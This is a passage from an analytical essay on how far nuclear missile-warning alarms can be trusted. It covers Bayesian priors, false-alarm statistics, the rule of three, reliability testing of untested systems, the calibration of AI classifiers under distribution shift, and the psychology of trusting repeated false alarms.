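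A real alarm reports not just an attack but a number of missiles, their launch points and their tracks. The likelihood ratio then compares how often that exact picture would appear in an attack with how often it would appear without one. In June 1980 staff rejected the false data partly because the numbers followed no sequence that a real launch would produce. They judged that an attack was very unlikely to look like that. They were right, but they relied on an idea of how an attack would unfold, since they had no past attacks for comparison. An attacker who did something unexpected could also produce a display that seemed to make no sense. Ignorance about real attacks therefore matters more when officers judge the details of an alarm than when they consider only whether it went off.

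### The probability before the alarm

The example's ordinary-day prior of 1 in 100,000 comes to about 0.4 percent a year. Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war are often higher. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, estimated that nuclear deterrence between the United States and Russia fails at a rate of around one percent a year, according to Barrett and colleagues. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) uses Bayes' theorem and other statistical reasoning to put the expected probability of nuclear war over a sixty-six-year period at more than 50 percent, which is also about one percent a year if spread evenly. With a prior of one percent a year, the example's ordinary-day alarm would mean an 8 percent chance of an attack instead of 3 percent.

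The prior that a warning officer needs is the probability that someone else has fired. Neither estimate provides this, because both include wars that the officer's own country might start by mistake, for instance by responding to a false alarm.

The agreement between the two estimates is also less reassuring than it looks. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war but declined to give a probability, because experts dispute how close the incidents came to it.

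An annual average is of little use for estimating the risk on a particular day. Hellman argues in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* that the risk has varied greatly from year to year, with a peak in the Cuban missile crisis, and recommends giving a range. The example's crisis prior of 1 in 100 a day adds up to about a 12 percent chance of an attack over thirteen days, the usual length given for the Cuban crisis. A reader who finds that too high might prefer 1 in 1,000 a day, which would lower the chance of an attack given an alarm from 97 percent to 77 percent. Counting alarms cannot settle which prior is better, because that depends on what the other government intends.

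### False alarms in a crisis

Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate in peacetime, but the rate in a crisis could be quite different, and Marsh's thesis helps to show by how much. Marsh assumed an average of one false alarm a year and calculated how often two would overlap, so that satellites and radars seemed to confirm each other. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes from launch to impact, and carrying out a launch order takes three minutes, so the second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. The probability is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. Marsh concluded that a double false alarm should happen no more than once in about 19,467 years.

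This figure depends on two assumptions. One is that the United States is at peace. Under the Cold War rules for a crisis, a single false alarm was enough for a high-confidence report if intelligence already pointed to an attack. By Marsh's figures, false high-confidence reports would then occur once a year instead of once in more than 19,000 years. That increase is much larger than the hundredfold increase in the worked example.

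Marsh also assumed that false alarms in the two systems are independent. *Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of slides on nuclear command systems, summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary. Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false information at the same time, unless they shared a way of failing. Even a few shared failures would make Marsh's figure badly wrong. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both systems, double false alarms would happen about once a century. In November 1979, a single test scenario appeared on the displays of several command posts at once, though the radars were unaffected.

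A crisis could also produce more false alarms for other reasons. Both sides move forces, put more aircraft and submarines on patrol, and may interfere with each other's sensors. Rule-based software often performs poorly in new situations, as Horowitz and colleagues observe, and machine-learning software has a similar weakness when its inputs differ from its training data. A classifier trained on years of ordinary launches would receive many unfamiliar inputs during a crisis, when its errors matter most.

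The crisis rules could also lead a president to count the same evidence twice. Barrett and colleagues compare NORAD's use of strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior that officers combine with the satellite and radar data. If NORAD reports "high confidence" partly because tensions are high, a president who treats those tensions as further reason to believe the report applies the prior a second time. In the worked example, a crisis prior of 1 in 100 and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 33 give a 25 percent chance of an attack. Someone who thought the 25 percent came from the sensors alone would raise it further because of the crisis and overestimate the chance of an attack.

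The same problem can arise with software that combines sensor data and intelligence into one score. The user needs to know whether the score already includes the political situation. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an analyst who must either warn of an attack or wait to learn more, and the model allows for correlated signals. A user who sees only the final score can't correct for that correlation.

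### How much a clean record proves

A long run without failures, which people often treat as proof of reliability, only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. Statisticians estimate that limit with the rule of three. If a system has had no failures in *n* independent trials, then with 95 percent confidence its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

The rule gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time. If the chance of failure in each trial is *u*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *u* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

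For example, Barrett and colleagues know of no American missile attack conference ever being held, and they date the current warning system to about 1975. That gives 37 years, up to 2012, without a false alarm at the highest level. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.08 a year, or one in 12 years, so the worked example's rate of one in ten years is slightly too high to fit this record. The public count stops in 1983, so the record may be incomplete. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known.

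The same 37 years contain no real attack either, so the record alone allows a prior probability of attack of up to 8 percent a year. With that prior, the example's ordinary-day alarm would mean about a 42 percent chance of an attack. The record is therefore consistent with an ordinary-day alarm meaning anything from almost no risk to nearly even odds of an attack.

The rule also assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. When engineers replace the software, the count starts again, at least for the parts they changed. A new system that has run for a year without a false attack assessment could still have a rate of three a year. At that rate, an alarm in the example's crisis would mean about a 53 percent chance of an attack. There are even fewer trials in crises. A system that went through a whole thirty-day crisis without a false assessment could still give false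 alarms on as many as one day in ten in such conditions. An alarm in a crisis would then mean about an 8 percent chance of an attack. These are the highest false-alarm rates consistent with such records. The true rates may be far lower, but a user with only the record couldn't tell.

The rule of three puts no lower limit on the hit rate. The trials would have to be attacks, and the record contains none, so *n* is zero.

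It would also take centuries to show that an alarm on an ordinary day deserves belief. For such an alarm to mean at least even odds of an attack, the system in the example would need a false-alarm rate below one in about 300 years. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 900 years of operation without a false alarm.

Engineers who build aircraft and other safety-critical systems face the same difficulty. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour prompted their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Demonstrating such a low probability by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. The 1993 paper argued that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers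 can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two ways around it. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, but they still need too much testing. The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. Its benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which Butler and Finelli found nobody could show for failures so rare. Marsh's figure of 19,467 years also depends on unproven independence, and so would a warning system that used two AI models to check each other.

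*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, demonstrates that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Launch detection is a good candidate, because thousands of real launches supply the trials. Engineers can also replay recorded data to a new program and test it on years of quiet days in a week. Claims about attacks are harder to support, because the record contains no attacks and engineers would have to simulate them.

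One method from reliability research, conservative Bayesian inference, combines a clean record with what engineers already have reason to believe from the design, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. Suppose an engineer who has studied a system is 90 percent sure that it will wrongly report an attack on no more than 1 day in 100,000, but needs to support only the much weaker claim that it will do so on no more than 1 day in 1,000. The method assumes that, if the engineer is mistaken, the true rate is just above 1 in 1,000, because that error takes the longest to rule out with a clean record. Confidence in the weaker claim rises from 90 to about 93 percent after one year without a false report, and to 99.7 percent after ten.

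So a modest record can justify a good deal of confidence when there is sound engineering behind it. But the method needs trials, and a record without attacks contains no trials of the hit rate. If the same engineer is 90 percent sure that the system would report a real attack, that confidence stays at 90 percent however long the record gets, because it rests entirely on the engineer's argument.

### Models of war by false alarm

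Several researchers have used the American false-alarm figures to estimate the risk of accidental war. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, assumed that in a serious crisis both superpowers would adopt launch on warning, firing before the incoming missiles land and on less evidence than usual. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

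In models of this kind, an alarm counts as dangerous if staff have not explained it by the time leaders must decide. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted the approach, assumed that the times needed to explain alarms follow an exponential distribution. If the average time is *y* minutes and leaders have *w* minutes, the share of alarms still unexplained is *e* to the power −*w*/*y*. With an average of 3.5 minutes, 40 percent of alarms are still unexplained after 3.25 minutes, but only 0.3 percent after 20 minutes. Barrett and colleagues gave American leaders under launch on warning roughly the shorter time for submarine-launched missiles and the longer time for land-based ones. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on which kind of missile the display shows. It also depends on the shape of the distribution, which Barrett and colleagues chose for mathematical reasons and suggest checking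 against data.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as a false alarm. Marsh criticised an earlier simulation by Sennott and Crissey for counting all conferences on possible threats, which Marsh considered routine displays that staff resolved before anyone senior had to make a decision. There were 999 such conferences from 1977 to 1983 and only six threat assessment conferences, so the choice changes the false alarm rate by a factor of more than 160. Marsh is right about peacetime, but the larger number becomes more relevant in a crisis, when officers might treat an unexplained signal from one sensor as evidence of attack.

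Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed of these models in 2013. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must happen together and adds the rates of separate routes to the accident. In one route to war, a false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference, then a missile attack conference, and finally a decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues took the false-alarm rates from American figures for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's system behaves in much the same way. They used ranges for the uncertain numbers and ran the model 10,000 times with different values.

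In the model's main version, the average risk of a launch in response to a false alarm was 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 percent to 7 percent, a 350-fold range. About half of the risk came from crises, although the model's inputs imply an average of only about 14 hours of crisis a year.

For a failure that has not occurred in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then adjust for the clean record, which gives an average estimate of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). They knew of one case in which leaders had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a false warning, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, and Russia did not launch. The average estimate is therefore a one in three chance that leaders in calm times would launch after a false warning that serious. For a crisis they had no cases, so the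 average is one in two. These figures mostly reflect the starting assumption, because there is almost no evidence to move it.

If threat assessment conferences had been rarer, there would be fewer cases of officers declining to escalate one to a missile attack conference, and the model would estimate a higher chance of escalation the next time. A lower false-alarm rate therefore reduces the estimated risk by less than one would expect. This makes some sense, since people who have handled fewer false alarms have given less evidence of how they would handle another. But the effect comes from the statistics, not from any observation that officers get worse with less practice.

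Barrett and colleagues recommend paying more attention to the ranges and trends than to particular outputs. They checked their model by applying the rule of three to 37 years without an accidental nuclear war. That record would count against any model whose average estimate of the risk is above 8 percent a year. Theirs passes, but they acknowledge that many readers will find 8 percent too high for the test to be much use. RAND, an American research organisation, has found that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk. The models are useful for comparing remedies, such as keeping missile submarines further from the other side's coast. They can't help an officer estimate the hit rate, because they cover only what happens when there is no attack.

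### Can a probability be right about something that may happen once?

If a system is calibrated, about 3 in 100 of the alarms to which it gives a 3 percent chance of an attack will be real. But there may never be 100 such alarms, and one real attack might destroy both the system and the people keeping its records, so it is reasonable to doubt whether the 3 percent means anything.

The probability of an attack can be interpreted as how strongly someone should believe that one is under way. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on combining warning signals, defines probability this way and warns that the figures may be fuzzy because there is so little evidence behind them. On this view, a probability can be reasonable or unreasonable given the evidence, even if nobody can check it by counting past cases. An officer who says 97 percent in a crisis can set out the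 prior and the false-alarm rate behind the figure, and others can dispute either.

Another answer is to treat each day as a separate trial. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that a probability of nuclear war is meaningless without a stated period. Once it is expressed as a rate per day or per year, there are many trials. But at a rate of 1 in 100,000 days, one attack would be expected in about 270 years. Weapons and governments will change over that time, so the trials would not be alike.

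Even so, a record of nothing but false alarms can expose some badly calibrated probabilities. If a system gives an attack a 97 percent chance and there is no attack, the outcome is one that should happen only 3 percent of the time. One such error is a good reason to doubt the system. If a rival system had given the same alarm a 25 percent chance of being real, the outcome would favour the rival by 25 to 1, because the rival gave a false alarm a 75 percent chance and the first system gave it 3 percent. It would therefore have been useful in October 1979 to know what probability NORAD meant by "high confidence", since nobody could score the phrase against the outcome without a number.

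Low probabilities are much harder to test. Suppose a system assigns a 3 percent probability of a real attack to every alarm. By the rule of three, about a hundred alarms in a row would have to be false before the record could reject that figure with 95 percent confidence. At one alarm every ten years, that would take a thousand years.

The alarms that can be scored this way also come almost entirely from ordinary days. An officer who learned from them to give every alarm a 3 percent chance of being real could be perfectly calibrated while peace lasted. In the worked example's crisis, the same officer would still give an alarm a 3 percent chance of being real when the actual chance was 97 percent.

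## Can exercises, tests and other events stand in for a real attack?

Engineers often vouch for systems that have never faced the event they were built for. They test the parts separately, use physics to calculate how the parts will behave together, and leave enough margin to absorb moderate errors in the calculation. If this approach works for a warning system, exercises and simulations could be used to estimate its hit rate, which can't be measured from a record with no real attacks.

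### Warheads certified without explosions

The United States has kept nuclear warheads in service without an explosive test since September 1992, according to Losey (2025), in *Experts*. President Trump called for new tests in October 2025, but the energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion.

*Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditors, explains that before 1992, confidence in a warhead relied heavily on designers with long experience of successful tests. The weapons laboratories have since developed a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the method in 2004 because the halt to testing had ruled out a direct check.

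Engineers using this method break the explosion into steps, each with a minimum it must reach. For example, the weapon's first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. The engineers subtract the energy needed from the energy they expect to get the margin, then compare the margin with the uncertainty in their estimates. If the second stage needs 5 units, they expect the first to release 8, and their estimates could be off by 1, the margin is 3 units, or three times the uncertainty.

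The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that this method could in principle help certify a new warhead that nobody had ever exploded, if the design was close enough to ones that had worked in past tests. The margins should be at least about three times the uncertainties, and experiments without a nuclear explosion should fill any gaps in knowledge. A design that lay between two tested ones would be much easier to justify than one that went beyond them.

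Some historical evidence supports trusting predictions about untested systems. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing the design, and the designers of the first bombs predicted the yields to within a factor of two. Warning officers could tolerate an error of that size for some purposes, because halving the hit rate barely changes what they should believe after an alarm.

However, today's warhead designers can draw on more than a thousand past explosions, including failures that produced little or no nuclear yield. Even with that archive, the laboratories had no agreed way to measure how similar two designs are. Improving one margin can also reduce another. For example, adding plutonium may increase the yield but make a nuclear explosion more likely in an accident. The National Academies also warn that the method cannot certify a warhead without experiments and experienced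 designers to interpret them.

Warning engineers have a comparable archive of launches. They can measure how much brighter an engine plume is than the dimmest source a satellite can detect, which is a margin in the same sense. But they have no archive of attacks, so they don't know how little sign of hostile intent a real attack might give. An attacker can also look for gaps in what the engineers have tested, a problem that doesn't arise with plutonium.

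### Missiles that never flew the wartime route

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, examines how American engineers and officers came to believe their figures for missile accuracy. They had little direct evidence of how the missiles would perform in a war. In 1962 the US Navy fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead from a submarine, in a test called Frigate Bird, but the following year a treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. After that, the services tested missiles and live warheads separately.

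American land-based missiles also flew a different route in tests, going west from California to Kwajalein lagoon in the Marshall Islands instead of north towards the Soviet Union, as they would have in a war. The physicist Richard Garwin explained why this mattered in a 1980 article in The New York Review of Books. A group of missiles can land close together and still miss the target, and the distance from the centre of the group to the target is called the bias. Testers measured the bias and adjusted the guidance to correct it. But the bias changed with every new model of missile and even with a slightly different range, and nobody had managed to calculate it beforehand. On the northern route, the missiles would meet different gravity, winds and air density, and the first shots would be fired in the war, so nobody could measure and correct the bias in advance.

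James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, had made much the same point in 1974, when he told senators that flights from the test range were not very helpful for working out accuracy against targets in the Soviet Union. A Pentagon colonel disagreed, saying that gravity and the atmosphere "are unimportant if we have done our homework right".

Garwin was right that test flights alone could not reveal the bias on a new route. But the colonel was partly right too, because engineers could study the route without firing missiles along it. Satellites had already measured the gravity over the Arctic fairly precisely. In *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, Arthur and Kemp (2025) simulate whole flights and separate the errors from gravity, the atmosphere and the instruments. An engineer with good measurements can use this kind of model to estimate how much a new route would affect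 accuracy.

A model can still leave out something important. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) calls this the problem of relevance. Testers have to decide whether a test resembles real use in every way that matters, but they have no rigorous way to check that they have thought of everything. Downer cites MacKenzie's finding that engineers who worked directly on missile tests privately doubted how well the results would apply in operational use.

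MacKenzie called the wider pattern a "certainty trough". The people who produce a piece of technical knowledge know its weaknesses and are fairly uncertain about it. Users committed to the programme are more confident, and outsiders who oppose it are the most doubtful. A blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that this mixes up how close people are to the work with what their political interests are. The objection seems fair, since Barry Goldwater, one of the best-known missile sceptics, was running for president and favoured bombers. But the pattern still gives warning officers a reason to ask a simulator's builders what they doubt about it, because those doubts may not reach the command post.

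### When a test also has to impress people

Missile defence is a closer comparison, because the system has to find a warhead among decoys and other objects. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) reports that in early American tests, the defenders usually knew when the target would arrive and from which direction. The target carried a satellite-navigation transmitter or a radar beacon, because no suitable radar could follow the first part of its flight unaided. The decoys gave off very different heat from the warhead, which made them easy to tell apart. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that for a test in May 2017, the Missile Defense Agency and its contractors positioned two powerful radars to follow the target's expected path, and put one of them on Wake Island specifically for the test.

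Some of this simplicity was reasonable, since engineers need simple tests before hard ones. But Spinardi argues that the tests also had to persuade Congress and the public that the system worked. After several failures, persuading them became more important than learning, and the tests became less demanding. The same could happen with warning software if a contractor or a command needs an exercise to go well.

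Supporters of early deployment argued, with some justification, that the military would learn more by using the system than by testing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argues that software becomes reliable only when people use it in earnest and correct the errors that emerge, and that small changes in conditions can expose new ones. Downer similarly argues that airliners are safe because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from the many similar aircraft already flying, instead of depending on tests and calculations alone.

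Warning crews can learn about launches this way but not about attacks, and they would lose some of the benefit each time the command replaced its software.

### What 300 simulated attacks can show

Suppose a system recognises all of 300 simulated attacks. By the rule of three, we can be 95 percent confident that it would miss at most about 1 percent of attacks like these, but we learn nothing about how well it would recognise other kinds.

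If there is a 70 percent chance that a real attack would resemble the simulations, the overall hit rate could be as low as 69.3 percent, which is 70 percent of 99 percent. Running 3,000 simulations of the same kind would raise this minimum only to 69.9 percent. Engineers would gain much more by simulating a wider range of attacks. The 70 percent is a guess about the enemy's plans, and it may be too high if the enemy knows which attacks the system can recognise and chooses a different kind.

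The 300 simulations may also provide less evidence than they seem to, because they could be ten scenarios with thirty small variations of each. If the system always responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the simulations amount to only ten trials, and the minimum hit rate falls to about 74 percent, even for attacks like those simulated.

Every simulated attack reflects its designers' ideas about how many missiles the enemy would fire, from where and in what order. Officers can say whether a simulation looks realistic, but like the designers, they have never seen a real attack. When a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display in 1979, it looked convincing partly because it was the kind of attack officers expected.

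Engineers can check some parts of a simulator against real events. Safeguard, an American missile-defence system of the 1970s, was so complex that its evaluators relied heavily on simulation. According to *SAFEGUARD SYSTEM EVALUATION*, they used data from live missile targets near Kwajalein to help validate the simulation. Warning engineers can likewise check the plumes and flight paths in a simulated attack against data from real launches, but they have no real attack to compare with its overall plan.

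If engineers train a classifier on simulated attacks, all its examples of attacks will be synthetic and nearly all its peaceful examples will be real. The classifier could then get a perfect score by learning to distinguish simulated data from real data, perhaps because the simulator's background noise is a little too smooth. In a real attack the data would come from real sensors, so the classifier might label it peaceful.

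A classifier trained on simulated attacks and recorded peaceful launches may learn to detect traces of the simulator rather than signs of an attack. Engineers can reduce this risk by simulating peaceful launches too, and by adding simulated missiles to recorded sensor data. They can then check whether a program can distinguish a simulated test launch from a recorded one. If it can, the simulator is leaving traces that a classifier could use. Otherwise, they have good evidence that the signals are realistic, though the simulated attack plan could still be wrong.

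### Which parts of an attack carry over

A stand-in needs to match a real attack only in whatever the system uses to reach the judgment in question. The same exercise may therefore be good evidence of how well the system makes one judgment but not another.

| What the system must judge | Possible stand-in | How well the result carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something is a missile | Test launches, space launches and missiles in regional wars | Very well for familiar missile types, less well for new ones |
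| Where it will land | Test flights with a known landing point | Well, if the missile doesn't manoeuvre unexpectedly |
| How large an attack is | Many simulated missiles added to real sensor data | Fairly well for computer capacity, less well for debris and damaged sensors |
| Whether the data are genuine | A team that plays the attacker and tries to deceive the system | Only for the tricks that the team thinks of |
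| Whether the enemy intends an attack | War games and past crises | Poorly |

A test launch is a good way to check whether sensors would detect a real attack, but not whether the system would correctly judge the intent behind it. The sensor results carry over because a missile's engines produce the same heat whether it carries a nuclear warhead or a dummy.

War games and past crises are weaker stand-ins. Players in a war game know nobody will die, and they may share the designers' assumptions about the enemy. Past crises involved real leaders with real fears, but they show only what a crisis without a nuclear attack looks like. That makes them more useful for estimating how often new software would raise a false alarm in a crisis.

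Exercises also cannot easily reproduce the condition of the people on duty during a real attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would be more realistic than an office demonstration, but it is hard to see how an exercise could make officers believe their families were about to be killed.

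### How confidence holds up when the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. In a crisis, jamming or a mass launch could produce sensor readings unlike any in the training data. The probability of an attack could also rise, so the same alarm would be far more likely to be real than on an ordinary day. The same data could also change in meaning. Launches from a certain site may always have been tests, but in a war the next one could be an attack.

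When only the prior probability has changed, users can correct for it with Bayes' rule once they have an estimate of the new prior. They can't do this if the meaning of the data has changed, because the old likelihood ratio is wrong too.

In a debate reported by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued that AI would probably fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis because nobody has training data for nuclear war. His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted to use AI to classify objects and calculate flight paths, since it might save minutes when a missile takes at most half an hour to arrive. They were partly talking about different tasks, and Scharre's argument is strongest for judging whether an attack is under way.

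Today's general-purpose models can solve many problems that don't appear in their training data, so Scharre's further claim that humans, unlike AI, can adapt to new situations is too strong for them. But a model that can solve unfamiliar problems may still be bad at estimating how likely its answers are to be right, and a warning officer needs it to do both.

Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other distortion. Accuracy fell as the distortion got worse, and the classifiers' confidence didn't fall enough to match. Engineers often improve calibration by adjusting a model's probabilities to match the frequencies in a set of test cases. This worked well on clean pictures but much less well on badly distorted ones. Averaging the outputs of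 several separately trained networks generally held up best, though it also got worse as the distortion increased.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that some recent image models were more accurate, better calibrated and less affected by changes in the pictures than earlier ones. Poor calibration under distribution shift is therefore not inevitable, but engineers have to measure calibration for each model and each kind of change. They can do this for blurred images but not for nuclear attacks.

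*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested language models on expert-level questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. The models of early 2025 got most of the questions wrong but usually reported high confidence. Those scores are out of date, and the test was deliberately hard, because its makers kept questions that earlier models had failed. But an enemy trying to deceive a warning system would also look for cases that it gets wrong, so a model's average calibration on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to its calibration against an opponent.

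Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This should reduce errors that come from a flaw in one dataset, and it fits with the good results Ovadia and colleagues got from combining networks. But if all the algorithms learned from simulations based on the same assumptions about the enemy, they could agree and still be wrong.

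### Can software recognise that it is out of its depth?

Engineers can also add software that detects unfamiliar inputs, so that the system can withhold its verdict or refer the input to a person. One simple method flags any input to which the classifier assigns low confidence, but this fails when the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Another method measures how far the input is from the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre of a cloud of data points, adjusted for the cloud's shape. The National Academies mention it as a possible way to decide whether a new warhead is close enough to tested ones.

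Such methods can catch a broken sensor or a completely new type of signal, but they can also fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how typical an image was of the training data. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher typicality scores to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves.

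Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have a basic flaw. They rely on a classifier that learns the features that help it tell its training categories apart, and it may ignore everything else. If a warning classifier has learned to distinguish missiles from aircraft by speed and altitude, a new weapon with the speed and altitude of an ordinary missile would look familiar, even if it differed in another important way.

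An enemy can exploit this by altering data to make a neural network give a confident wrong answer. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this vulnerability had no known solution. They also warned that an enemy could corrupt the training data. In either case, the detector might not flag anything unusual.

The opposite problem could arise in a crisis, when a detector might flag almost everything. A real attack would probably be unfamiliar, so officers who ignored flagged inputs could miss it. But many harmless events in a crisis would also be unfamiliar, so treating every flag as a possible attack would add to the false alarms. A flag is useful if it makes officers look at the raw data, but they can't tell from the flag alone whether the event is an attack.

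Engineers can at least test the detector on real events left out of the software's training data. For example, they could leave out every launch of one missile type, then check whether the software flags those launches and lowers its confidence. They could repeat this for each country and each type of missile. The National Academies recommend a similar check for warheads, in which designers use past anomalies and their fixes to test their definition of "close enough". If the software confidently misjudges the missiles that were left out, engineers have little reason to trust its confidence about an attack. Good results would be evidence that it can handle new missiles, though an attack may differ from the training data by much more.

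### Can a forecasting record fill the gap?

AI models now forecast wars, elections and other world events, and researchers can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A model used in a warning system might therefore already have thousands of scored forecasts and a good record of calibration. Good calibration on those events may not mean that its probability of a nuclear attack can be trusted.

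One of the best-known tests is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Some of the questions concern armed conflict. Forecasters receive a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between their probabilities and what happened. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model. From the trend, it expected models to catch up around the end of 2026.

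Even a model that beat the superforecasters could be badly wrong about surprise attacks, because a rare type of failure may barely change an average score. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 questions concerned surprise attacks that did happen, and the model gave each one a probability of zero. These would be the worst possible forecasts, but they would add only 0.002 to its average score, a tenth of the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025.

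The score is also of little use for checking very low probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both get almost perfect scores. But in the example of an alarm on an ordinary day, a prior of 1 in 100,000 would put the probability of an attack at about 3 percent, while a prior of 1 in 1,000 would put it at about 77 percent. Even if a model gave 10,000 independent events a chance of 1 in 100,000 each and none of them happened, we could conclude from the rule of three only that the true rate was probably below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the model's forecast.

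A forecasting record is more useful for checking the prior probability of an attack during a crisis, when that probability is higher. Researchers could collect cases in which a model gave a 1 percent chance that one country would strike another the next day, and count the strikes that followed. If the estimates were accurate, 1,000 such cases should include about ten strikes, enough to reveal a large error. But nearly all of these would be conventional strikes, and leaders may have very different reasons for starting a nuclear war. Someone would still have to judge how many of the crises that lead to a conventional strike might lead to a nuclear one.

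Forecasting is also a different task from warning. A forecaster usually has hours or days to read public reports, while a warning system has minutes to interpret sensor data that may be faulty or deceptive. A model's good record at estimating the risk of war tomorrow is therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge whether missiles are in the air now.

Past surprise attacks are hard to use as tests because a model's training data may include what happened. Researchers could give a model the intelligence that was available before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, or before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and ask for a probability, but the answer could draw on later histories of the attack. Removing the names and dates would help only if the model couldn't identify the events from the remaining details.

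## How do people set their trust when the only alarms have been false?

Officers and leaders have to decide how far to trust a warning system, even though they can't learn from its record or from a stand-in case how it would perform in a real attack. Psychologists have studied how people make this decision with other machines, and their results support two opposite predictions. One is that people who sit through false alarms learn to disregard them, so they might dismiss a warning of a real attack. The other is that people who have used a machine for years without trouble stop checking it, so they might believe a false alarm or overlook a real attack that the machine missed.

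Someone working with a warning system could learn to distrust it because every attack it has reported was false, or to trust it because it reports real launches correctly almost every day.

### Learning to ignore an alarm

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the first prediction with electric shocks, in experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). When participants were warned of a shock that Breznitz then cancelled, they showed less fear at the next warning. In one version, participants received three successive warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

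A missile warning also arrives in stages, first the satellite report and then the radar report. If officers behaved like these participants, their trust before the alarm would matter more than anything they learned afterwards. Procedures that make them wait for a second sensor should reduce this risk.

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, measured how people responded to alarms, which matters because people can feel less fear and still act. Bliss gave 138 students a task to do while alarms went off, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them. The other 10 percent or so responded to all or none. More urgent alarms and a harder main task changed the response rates only modestly.

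Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a poor strategy. A student who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will miss three quarters of the true ones. Responding to all of them or none would be better, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a quarter of the alarms are true, responding to all of them is worthwhile whenever missing a true alarm does more than three times as much harm as responding to a false one. If one alarm in 1,000 is true, missing it has to do more than 999 times as much harm.

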